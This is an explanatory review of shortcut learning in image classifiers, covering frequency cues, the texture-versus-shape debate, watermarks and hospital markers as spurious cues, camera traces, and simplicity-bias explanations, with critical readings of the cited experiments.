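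In ordinary photographs, the two kinds of frequency still tend to go together. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, varied them separately on CIFAR-10. They made the training labels alternate between more and less certain as the amount of a chosen stripe pattern in an image increased. The speed of the alternation sets the response frequency, and the width of the stripes sets the image frequency. At a fixed speed, the network fitted the alternation most readily for broad stripes. This could be because photographs have less energy in fine detail or because convolution favours coarse patterns, and the paper does not determine which. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found that making image classifiers simpler reduced their sensitivity to high image frequencies more than to low ones.

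In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) followed a ResNet-50 through training on CIFAR-10 and measured which image frequencies affected the loss most. Low frequencies had the most effect at the start, and the peak moved to high ones within about 20 passes through the data. They then filtered the images to add energy at high frequencies, leaving the low ones unchanged. Early training now followed the new distribution of energy, so the usual order from low to high frequencies is at least partly a property of photographs.

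Energy alone did not make the high frequencies useful. Lin and colleagues tested each network on images with the low frequencies removed. Accuracy was 43.2% for the network trained on unaltered images, 20.4% for the one trained with filters shared across all classes, and 79.0% for the one trained with separate filters for each class. The test images had the same filters as the training images, so the 79.0% mostly reflects a planted cue, much like the class-wise blur.

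Networks may also learn to use amplitude (how strong each wave is) earlier in training than phase (where the waves line up), which edges and outlines depend on. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a two-layer network to tell cotton from lace in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They tested it on the original test set and on a copy with the phases swapped between the two classes. Early in training, the network did about equally well on both, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches.

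Ricci and colleagues also prove that phase can be very hard to learn. When all frequencies are equally strong and the classes differ only in phase, a single artificial neuron needs on the order of N³ examples to learn from images with N values, or about 17 million when N is 256. With a spectrum like that of natural images, the number can fall to nearly N. A cue in the amplitudes, such as stripes or a blur, would thus tend to be learned before the shape of an object, though the proof covers a much simpler learner than a deep network.

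### Which class a network learns first

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, directly tested whether classifiers learn low image frequencies first. They divided the spectrum of a 32 × 32 image into four bands and made four artificial datasets, each using one band as a class marker. Every image mixes at least eight waves, drawn at random from the bands allowed for its class.

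| Class | Bands it draws from | Fixed pattern of waves |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The three bands other than the marker | Yes |
| C1 | The three bands other than the marker | No |
| C2 | All four bands | No |
| C3 | Only the marker band | No |

A ResNet-18 learned C3 first in all four datasets, within the first 500 training steps, and generally learned C0 next. Three other convolutional networks gave the same result for C3. This is inconsistent with networks always beginning with low frequencies, since the ResNet-18 should then have learned C3 early when the marker was the lowest band and late when it was the highest.

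The experiment rules out a fixed preference for low image frequencies, but a network could recognise C3 either by the one band it contains or by the absence of the other three. Either way, the result is compatible with spectral bias, because a rule that detects energy in one band can have a simple response even if that band is the highest.

Wang and colleagues also removed two of the four bands from the test images. C2 draws on the whole spectrum, so this should lower the accuracy of a network that used all of it. In the datasets marked by the lowest and the highest band, accuracy on C2 changed by only about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network had found a shortcut in the remaining bands. The network could also have treated C2 as the default answer for images without an obvious mark, in which case removing two bands would have had equally little effect.

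### Finding the frequencies behind a class

For photographs, Wang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes. They first compared the classes' average spectra. At each frequency (u, v), a class c gets a point for every class with less energy and loses one for every class with more:

$$\mathrm{ADCS}_c(u,v)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\operatorname{sign}\big(E_c(u,v)-E_{c'}(u,v)\big)$$

Here E is the average amplitude at that frequency. With ten classes, the score ranges from −9 to 9. Zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds scored low across almost the whole spectrum. A ResNet-18 learned to distinguish both classes early in training.

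A distinctive spectrum does not reveal what the finished network uses, so they also tested the network itself:

1. Remove one frequency from all images of a class and record how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency and rank the frequencies by the rise in loss.
3. Keep the top 5% for that class.
4. Strip every test image, whatever its class, down to those frequencies and let the network classify it.

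The true positive rate is the share of the class's own images that the network still labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of all other images that it now assigns to the class. For the ResNet-18, these rates were 0.80 and 0.12 for zebra and 0.54 and 0.19 for container ship. The reported rates imply 50 test images per class, so the network labelled 40 of the 50 zebras correctly and assigned 53 of the 450 other images to the zebra class. For container ship, the counts were 27 and 85.

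Identifying a shortcut takes both a high true positive rate and a high false positive rate. Together they show that a few frequencies are enough for a network to recognise the class, and that these frequencies also lead it to assign other images to that class. The same network recognised 40 of 50 Siamese cats from the top 5% of their frequencies but labelled only 16 of the other 450 images "Siamese cat", so those frequencies may carry real evidence of a cat. A VGG-16 that saw only the frequencies for "ox" gave that label to 67 non-oxen but recognised just 11 of the 50 oxen, so it was hardly using those frequencies to identify oxen.

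Even then, the difference between the rates matters, because a network that answered "zebra" to any heavily filtered picture would score 1 on both without using a zebra cue. Wang and colleagues set no threshold for either rate. The difference is larger for zebra than for container ship, so the evidence for zebra is stronger. Three of every four images the network labeled "container ship" were something else.

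The ranking method removes one frequency at a time, so it can underrate two frequencies that carry the same information, because removing either may barely raise the loss. Removing a strong frequency also changes the picture more than removing a weak one, which alone could raise the strong frequency's rank.

On unfiltered test images, the ResNet-18 mistook only one of the 450 non-zebra images for a zebra. The ordinary test therefore does not reveal the shortcut, just as a test set full of cows on grass does not reveal that a network relies on the grass. Wang and colleagues show one photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes that the network confidently labelled "zebra". This shows that the stripes can mislead the network, but it is only one example.

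### Other networks and other cut-offs

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with other networks and with three kinds of data augmentation. AutoAugment and AugMix vary the training images automatically, and SIN replaces object textures to emphasise shapes. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, with the top 5% of frequencies.

| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
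|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.80 / 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 0.16 / 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.34 / 0.03 |
| ResNet-18 with SIN | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.04 |
| VGG-16 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.66 / 0.04 |
| ViT-B, frequencies from ResNet-18 with SIN | 0.46 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.25 | 0.82 / 0.22 |

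Container ships show a frequency shortcut most consistently. Zebras show one clearly only in the plain ResNet-18, although every network was trained on the same zebras. Changing the augmentation often moved the shortcut to another class instead of removing it. With SIN, the signs of a shortcut disappeared for zebras and ships but became much stronger for Siamese cats, which the network apparently recognised by a coarse outline.

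The last row concerns ViT-B, a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues reused the frequencies ranked for the ResNet-18 trained with SIN instead of ranking new ones for the transformer. It scored 0.92 and 0.25 on container ships, and they take this as evidence that shortcuts transfer between models. Transfer is plausible for Siamese cats, where both networks have high rates, but not for container ships, because the ResNet-18 recognised only 6% of the ships from these frequencies and so had no shortcut to transfer. The container ship result does show that a transformer can assign the class from a small part of the spectrum.

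The choice of 5% also affects the outcome. The plain ResNet-18's true positive rate for zebras is 0.38 with the top 1% of frequencies, 0.80 with the top 5% and 0.90 with the top 10%, as one would expect of a real cue spread over several frequencies. For oxen, the VGG-16's scores fall as more frequencies are kept, from 0.76 and 0.36 with the top 1% to 0.22 and 0.15 with the top 5%, and 0.10 and 0.11 with the top 10%. A class is unlikely to depend on a few frequencies that stop working when more of the picture is available, so some of these apparent shortcuts probably result from the filtering.

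### Horses for zebras, fishing vessels for container ships

A shortcut should help on new images that contain the cue and fail on those that don't. To test this, Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-SCT, which has ten classes of 70 images each, in seven styles such as cartoons, sketches, sculptures and toys. Each class replaces one of the ten classes the networks had learned. For example, zebras are replaced by horses, which have a similar shape but no stripes, and container ships by fishing vessels, which have similar textures but a somewhat different shape. The network is scored as correct on a horse if it answers "zebra".

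The plain ResNet-18 correctly classified 37% of all images, 3% of the horses (2 of 70) and 43% of the fishing vessels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stripe cue had kept the network from learning the shape of a zebra, and that the network only appeared to generalise to fishing vessels because they still contained the ship cue.

That illusion is a danger in any test on new data, because a test set can look very different from the training set and still contain the cue. The network then scores well for the wrong reason. Researchers who plant a cue, such as the class-wise blur, can expose the effect by testing the same images with and without it. They can't add or remove a cue so cleanly in ordinary photographs, so the ImageNet-SCT results are much harder to interpret.

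The horses are a weak test because a network that had learned both a zebra's shape and its stripes would have good reason to reject an animal without stripes, especially with "ox" among the possible answers. Even the ResNet-18 trained with SIN, which showed no sign of a zebra shortcut, labelled none of the 70 horses "zebra". None of the six networks in this test gave that label to more than four horses.

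The SIN-trained network did best on the fishing vessels, with 64% correct, although it showed no shortcut for container ships. When Wang and colleagues kept only the plain ResNet-18's ship frequencies in the new images, that network labelled 21% of the fishing vessels "container ship", compared with 34% of all the other images. Those frequencies alone evidently did not help the ResNet-18 pick out the vessels, so they cannot easily explain its above-average score on the full pictures.

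Tabby cats, which replace Siamese cats, were meant to be another example of a persistent cue. Wang and colleagues report above-average results for them, but the plain ResNet-18 classified only 27% correctly. That network's highest rate was 61%, for fire trucks, which replace trailer trucks, a class for which the method had found no shortcut. Ordinary similarity between the old and new classes may therefore explain much of the variation.

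### From ten classes to all of ImageNet

Experiments with ten classes don't show whether frequency shortcuts matter in larger tasks. With a thousand classes, few frequencies may belong to only one class, or the larger task may make a network more likely to learn quick solutions. Wang and colleagues expected the second outcome but could not easily test it, because an image 224 pixels wide has about 25,000 separate frequencies, and removing each in turn from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take over a billion classifications.

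*Do ImageNet-trained Models Learn Shortcuts?* (CVPR 2025) introduced a way to search for frequency shortcuts with less computation, and found them in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. This confirms the main 2023 finding at full scale and gives stronger evidence for the claim about transformers than the borrowed frequencies did. The study also found that rules based on these shortcuts can perform well, so a model with a good score may still rely on them.

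### When the low frequencies are the shortcut

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images in which texture itself matters, such as tissue under a microscope, fabrics and ground surfaces, rather than objects with outlines, like zebras and container ships. They used the discrete cosine transform to sort each image's frequencies from low to high, removed some from both the training and test images, and trained a new ResNet-50 each time.

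Removing a few of the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%. On tissue images, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%, close to the 90% of a specialised model more than ten times as large. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3%. Şirin and colleagues attribute the difference to shading and camera effects, which a network can learn quickly even though fine texture predicts the class better.

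Here the cue lowered accuracy even on test images from the same collection, whereas a shortcut usually works on those images and fails only elsewhere. The gain from removing low frequencies may have another cause, however. Low frequencies hold most of an image's energy, and Şirin and colleagues rescaled the images after removing these frequencies. The remaining fine detail therefore became larger relative to the full range of values, which could make it easier to learn even if the low frequencies had never misled the network. Rescaling the fine detail without removing anything would help separate the two explanations.

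They also measured reliance by removing one group of frequencies at a time from the test images only. For ground surfaces, the lowest frequency alone accounted for 28% of accuracy, and for 47% when they shrank the images from 224 to 56 pixels across. These figures are harder to interpret than the retraining results because the lowest frequency is the average brightness, and a network that has never seen an image without it may fail simply because the picture is unfamiliar.

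The same caution applies to large pretrained models, which Şirin and colleagues kept fixed while training only a linear classifier on top. On ground surfaces, removing low frequencies improved DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%, left the larger DINOv3's about the same at first, and sharply reduced that of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They conclude that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. But they define a low-frequency shortcut as one whose removal improves accuracy, so CLIP's drop shows that it depends on low frequencies, not that they are misleading.

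This dependence does more harm when image conditions change. Simulated fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, lowered the accuracy of networks trained on full texture images by as much as 70%. Removing those frequencies from the training and test images recovered up to 40%, but it also made the networks rely more on fine detail. As a result, blur, which mainly affects high frequencies, sometimes hurt these networks, though it did little harm to the networks trained on full images.

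NICO++, an image dataset that shows the same kinds of object in six settings, including grass, water and rock, is the closest case to cows on grass. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on four settings and tested them on another. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one such test and 4% in another, which suggests that the networks had learned, in part, the broad colour and brightness of the background.

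## Texture, local shape and camera traces in ordinary photographs

Some textures, such as a zebra's stripes, are frequency cues. Texture can also be a local cue, because a small patch of fur or scales may be enough to identify an animal. For years researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on such patches or on the shape of the whole object. Photographs also contain accidental cues, such as watermarks and camera traces, that resemble a planted pixel or blur.

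### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 labelled the original cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the altered one "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

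The full test has 1,280 such pictures in 16 everyday categories. Geirhos and colleagues made them from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, using only photographs that all four networks in the test classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape share}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

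The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which seem a simpler test than the style-transfer pictures. The networks had never been trained on silhouettes or line drawings, however, so their errors might come from unfamiliarity. The style-transfer pictures were meant to look more like photographs.

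The bias is not built into the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues made the SIN dataset, used in the zebra experiments, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on SIN had a shape share of 81%, but it classified only 60.18% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.13% after normal training.

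### Classifiers limited to small patches

The bias may arise because networks can largely solve ImageNet without using shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed this with BagNet, a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so that each final feature depends on only a small square of pixels. A linear classifier scores every square for every class, and the network averages the scores, so the arrangement of the squares does not affect the result.

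With squares 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of an image 224 pixels wide, BagNet's five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.6% of images. With squares 17 pixels wide, each covering about 0.6% of the image, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

Some of the most informative squares contain shortcuts similar to the grass behind a cow. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people often hold up their catch for photographs.

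Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on the repainted images. The table gives their results, where an answer again counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
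| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches evidently contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, but less of that information remains when the photographs are repainted. An ordinary network could still use more than small patches. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking several parts of an image, separately and together. When the parts were more than 30 pixels apart, the effect of masking them together in VGG-16 was close to the sum of their separate effects, as it would be in a BagNet. Distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

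They also scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which lowered VGG-16's accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm preserves statistics of a network's own internal features, which probably favours VGG-16. The algorithm also does not work for ResNets.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute both the cue-conflict test and its conclusion. They object that a network forced to choose may follow the more conspicuous cue, even if it relies more on the other in normal photographs. They add that style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour along with the texture, and fills the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture's class. They also note that the icons people clicked on showed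 silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count any pattern that repeats across an image as texture, so a picture full of bottles qualifies. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. A network that recognised a bottle by its neck could therefore be classed as biased towards texture under the first definition and towards shape under the second.

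Burgert and colleagues' own test weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains:

- For global shape, they cut the picture into 3 × 3 tiles, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffle them.
- For local shape, they shuffle 6 × 6 tiles, each about 37 pixels wide.
- For texture, they apply a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they convert the picture to greyscale.

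The experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for 0.2 seconds, and chose its category from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
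| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin transformer | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but little more than a quarter of it when the small image tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The effect was smaller in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, and in the transformers, and CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

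Architecture alone does not explain these differences, because modern training more than doubled the ResNet-50's result for local shape. That training included erasing rectangles from pictures and pasting in pieces of other pictures, which resembles shuffling tiles. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may have affected the results, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with broken-up pictures.

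Comparing texture with shape is harder because the alterations may not be equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while shuffling the small tiles leaves about 18% of the shape. These percentages aren't on a common scale either, because the shape measure compares edges position by position and so falls when a tile moves, even though the edges inside the tile are intact. The experiment therefore can't establish that a network relies more on shape than on texture by any particular amount.

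Comparing the two tile sizes avoids this problem. The basic ResNet-50 does not need the overall arrangement of an object but apparently needs intact pieces more than 37 pixels wide. If it relied on very fine texture, shuffling should have done less harm, because a randomly placed square 9 pixels wide lies entirely within one small tile about 61% of the time. For a square 33 pixels wide, the figure is only about 2%. So the result is compatible with a network that uses patches the size of the largest BagNet's, and it does not refute the older evidence for local cues.

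The edges between shuffled tiles also cause a substantial part of the accuracy loss, but not all of it. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues copied only the tile borders onto an unshuffled picture. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the borders alone and 6.9% after full shuffling. With a 4 × 4 grid, it kept 80.9% and 54.8%.

### A further test of shape and texture

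Kim, Lee and colleagues criticised both methods in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (March 2026). They showed the cue-conflict pictures to 22 people and asked them to name both the shape and the texture. The participants named the shape correctly in 78% of cases and the texture in only 42%. People in the original test may therefore have strongly preferred shape partly because they could not recognise some of the textures.

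Kim and colleagues also object to the shape share as a measure. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The texture bias also looks stronger when networks can choose any ImageNet class. Convolutional networks then gave the shape's class for 4% of the pictures and the texture's class for 21%, compared with 20% and 30% when they could choose only the test's own categories. By the formula above, these averages correspond to shape shares of 16% and 40%.

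Kim and colleagues' own test presents shape and texture separately. Shape pictures contain only white contours on black, and texture pictures contain rearranged patches from inside an object. The score for each picture is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct class, so second place counts as 1/2. Texture accounted for 49% of a ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% in the cue-conflict test. Kim and colleagues thus agree with Burgert and colleagues that this network does not rely strongly on texture.

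The near balance could also change with a different choice of classes. Kim and colleagues took the shapes from ten classes with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and the textures from ten others with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. The result shows that the network can use both cues, but not which one it would use in a photograph that contains both.

Their case against Burgert and colleagues' method is weaker. They say the method does not fully account for fine texture, which is fair, since the filter leaves about half of it. But they also fault the method for not showing a stronger preference for shape after training intended to produce one. That criticism assumes the training worked, which is something such a test should check.

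### Source tags and watermarks

A watermark is much more like a planted cue than fur or an outline is, because it has nothing to do with the object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an example in PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag near the bottom edge, usually on the left.

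They detected the tag with heatmaps, which divide a classifier's score among the pixels that contributed to it. They then grouped similar heatmaps automatically and found four ways the classifier recognised a horse. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag from a horse picture, and it changed its answer to "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car.

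This classifier was a Fisher-vector model, an older method that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small patches. The tag had little effect on a deep network trained on the same collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the older model divides an image into regions, which gives it direct access to position, while the deep network had already learned about animals from ImageNet. The normal test did not reveal the difference, since the two models' average precision for horses was 80.45% and 81.60%. The classification of at most about a fifth of the horse pictures could have depended on the tag, but Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report how far accuracy would fall without it.

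The deep network used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes by the strips added to make their pictures square. The researchers had filled these strips by repeating the pixels at the border, and in aeroplane pictures they were mostly plain blue. Grouping the heatmaps revealed this after inspecting them individually had not. Changing how the strips were filled strongly affected the network's output.

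ImageNet contains a watermark that deep networks use. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the centre, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts. Heatmaps showed that a ResNet-50 focused on the characters. None of the carton test pictures had the characters, and the network classified only 48% of these pictures correctly, compared with 76% of all test pictures.

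To measure the effect, Li and colleagues added a transparent Chinese watermark to every test picture. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average loss across all the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points. Some of this loss may come from the watermark covering part of the object. The ResNet-50's accuracy on carton pictures, however, rose by 40 points, which is cleaner evidence of the effect because covering an object should not make it easier to recognise.

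Larger models and more data reduced the effect but did not remove it. CLIP lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a collection of captioned images used to train some versions of CLIP. Training against texture did not prevent the shortcut either. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted ImageNet lost 17.3 points overall, less than the normal ResNet-50, but gained 52 on cartons.

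The shortcut also affects classes other than "carton". When Li and colleagues added the watermark, the ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.56 percentage points, so many of the new errors were probably other classes. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for affected classes in 20 networks. They placed seven random Chinese characters at a random position in each of 998 pictures and checked which classes consistently scored higher with the characters than without them. Besides "carton", these included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the characters.

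Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had much less effect, mainly on classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", so the networks were probably not reacting to writing in general. But a class's score can rise in every picture without changing the network's prediction, so the number of sensitive classes does not measure how much accuracy depends on the watermark.

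### Hospital markers in X-rays

Medical images carry marks of where they were taken, and a given disease is more common at some hospitals than others. A network can therefore diagnose more accurately by recognising the hospital. Testing it on images from other hospitals can expose this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, set up such a test with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions.

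*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Networks trained on a dataset from a single region, which the researchers had expected to contain fewer shortcuts, also did well on test images from that dataset and poorly on images from others.

The loss cannot be attributed to one marker, because patients and procedures also differ between hospitals. Removing a suspected marker is a more direct test, and Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which COVID-19 models did much worse without cues such as hospital tags. But removing visible tags may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks that still used source-specific cues after the researchers cropped the X-rays to the lungs. Possible cues include the patient's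 posture, since severely ill patients are more often X-rayed lying down, and the characteristic traces of a machine used only on a COVID-19 ward.

### Traces of cameras and image processing

A machine can leave traces across the whole image, as a class-wise blur does. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied such traces in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, using 47 pretrained networks that convert images into lists of features. They left the networks unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict from the features how an image had been processed.

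Networks trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, retained the most information about how an image had been processed. On ImageNet, classifiers using their features could exceed 80% accuracy in identifying the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing. Guessing would score 17% for compression and 33% for each of the other two. Networks trained without labels or captions generally retained the least.

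Cameras are harder to study because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving too little to recognise the object, and used different photographers for training and testing. The classifier still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with features from any of the caption-trained networks, and more than 30% of the time with features from some of them. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

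A trace can be present without affecting recognition. To test whether it does, Ramos and colleagues classified each image by the labels of the most similar training images. They gave training images from other classes the same JPEG quality as the test image, and those from its own class a different quality. This clearly lowered accuracy, most of all for the caption-trained networks. When they assigned the quality at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same quality, so the trace did serious harm only when it was correlated with the classes.

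They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture from each pair to search for the other. One network found the match almost every time when all the wrong pictures came from a different type of camera than the search picture. When they came from the same type, its success rate fell below 85%. This is stronger evidence than the experiment with covered pictures, because the same objects appear in both sets of photographs.

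Ramos and colleagues suspect that caption-trained networks keep these traces because their training includes little data augmentation. In a smaller experiment, adding augmentation left less information about image processing in the features. They could not establish the cause in the large published models, whose training data and methods are often undisclosed.

### The same network on different data

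Burgert and colleagues also tested how the training data affected the results by training ResNet-50s on several kinds of image with the same basic augmentation. On ordinary photographs, shuffling tiles did the most harm. Removing colour caused a large loss on most of the medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Weakening texture did much more harm on aerial and satellite images than on ordinary photographs or medical images.

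Classes within one dataset also differ. In ImageNet, 88.0% depended more on local shape than on texture by this measure. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls, which all have repeating patterns. When texture or colour was suppressed in aerial and satellite images, networks first trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy than networks without that earlier training.

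Relying on colour or texture is not necessarily a shortcut. The colour of a stained blood cell can be real evidence of its type, and texture may be almost the only thing that identifies a field seen from above. A source tag on a horse picture and a patch of zebra skin are both local cues, but the tag will be missing from most other pictures of horses. Measuring how large a cue is, or how much a network depends on it, therefore doesn't show whether the network will fail on new images.

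In the tile experiments, the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the small tiles were shuffled, although each tile still contained well over a thousand pixels. A fixed preference for the smallest possible cue would not produce this result, so it cannot explain why the same kind of network learns a planted pixel. In ordinary photographs, no single pixel reliably indicates the class, so a network has to use something larger.

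## Why training settles on the easy cue

If networks have no fixed preference for the smallest cue, they must learn a planted pixel because of how it compares with the other cues in the image. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations, and most of the evidence for them comes from artificial data or very simple networks.

### The simplest boundary

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute shortcuts to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. For example, in pictures of white swans and bears, a single colour threshold sorts nearly all of them and fails only on polar bears. A rule based on shape could sort them all but would need a more complex boundary.

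Their artificial examples are lists of 50 numbers. One number is a linear feature, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. The other 49 are "5-slab" features, in which the classes alternate over five separate ranges, so each needs four thresholds. Any one of the 50 features is enough to classify every example.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values between examples, so that it no longer indicated the label. Shuffling the linear feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once had no effect on the predictions, whether there were 49 or 249 of them. But when the linear feature was missing from the training data, the networks learned the slab features and classified everything correctly.

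Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every CIFAR-10 automobile and a handwritten 1 above every truck. Four convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, relied only on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained without the digits.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones are more reliable. In another experiment, the linear feature predicted the correct label for 95% of examples, and each slab feature did so for all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. They fitted at least 98.4% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the examples for which the linear feature predicted the wrong label.

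Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Their data have one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise inputs. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. This holds even if the classes lie much closer together on the linear feature, so training can favour a simple cue even when its amplitude is smaller. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows that training also favours a linear cue when the complex feature is whether two binary inputs differ.

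The one-pixel cue is simple by this measure because its extreme colour lies at a corner of the cube of possible colours, where a single plane can separate it from nearly all the others. But the measure does not fit autoregressive noise, which networks learn readily even though it is not linearly separable.

The lack of a general definition of simplicity bias is a known problem. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work used partly artificial data because features are easier to define in such data. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

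Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) describes work by Teney and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights already favour simple functions. If so, at least part of the bias comes from the architecture and not from gradient descent. Training can still work around it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that trains a network, records the strongest directions in its weights, and trains again while blocking those directions. With this method, a network learned complex features in a test with extreme simplicity bias.

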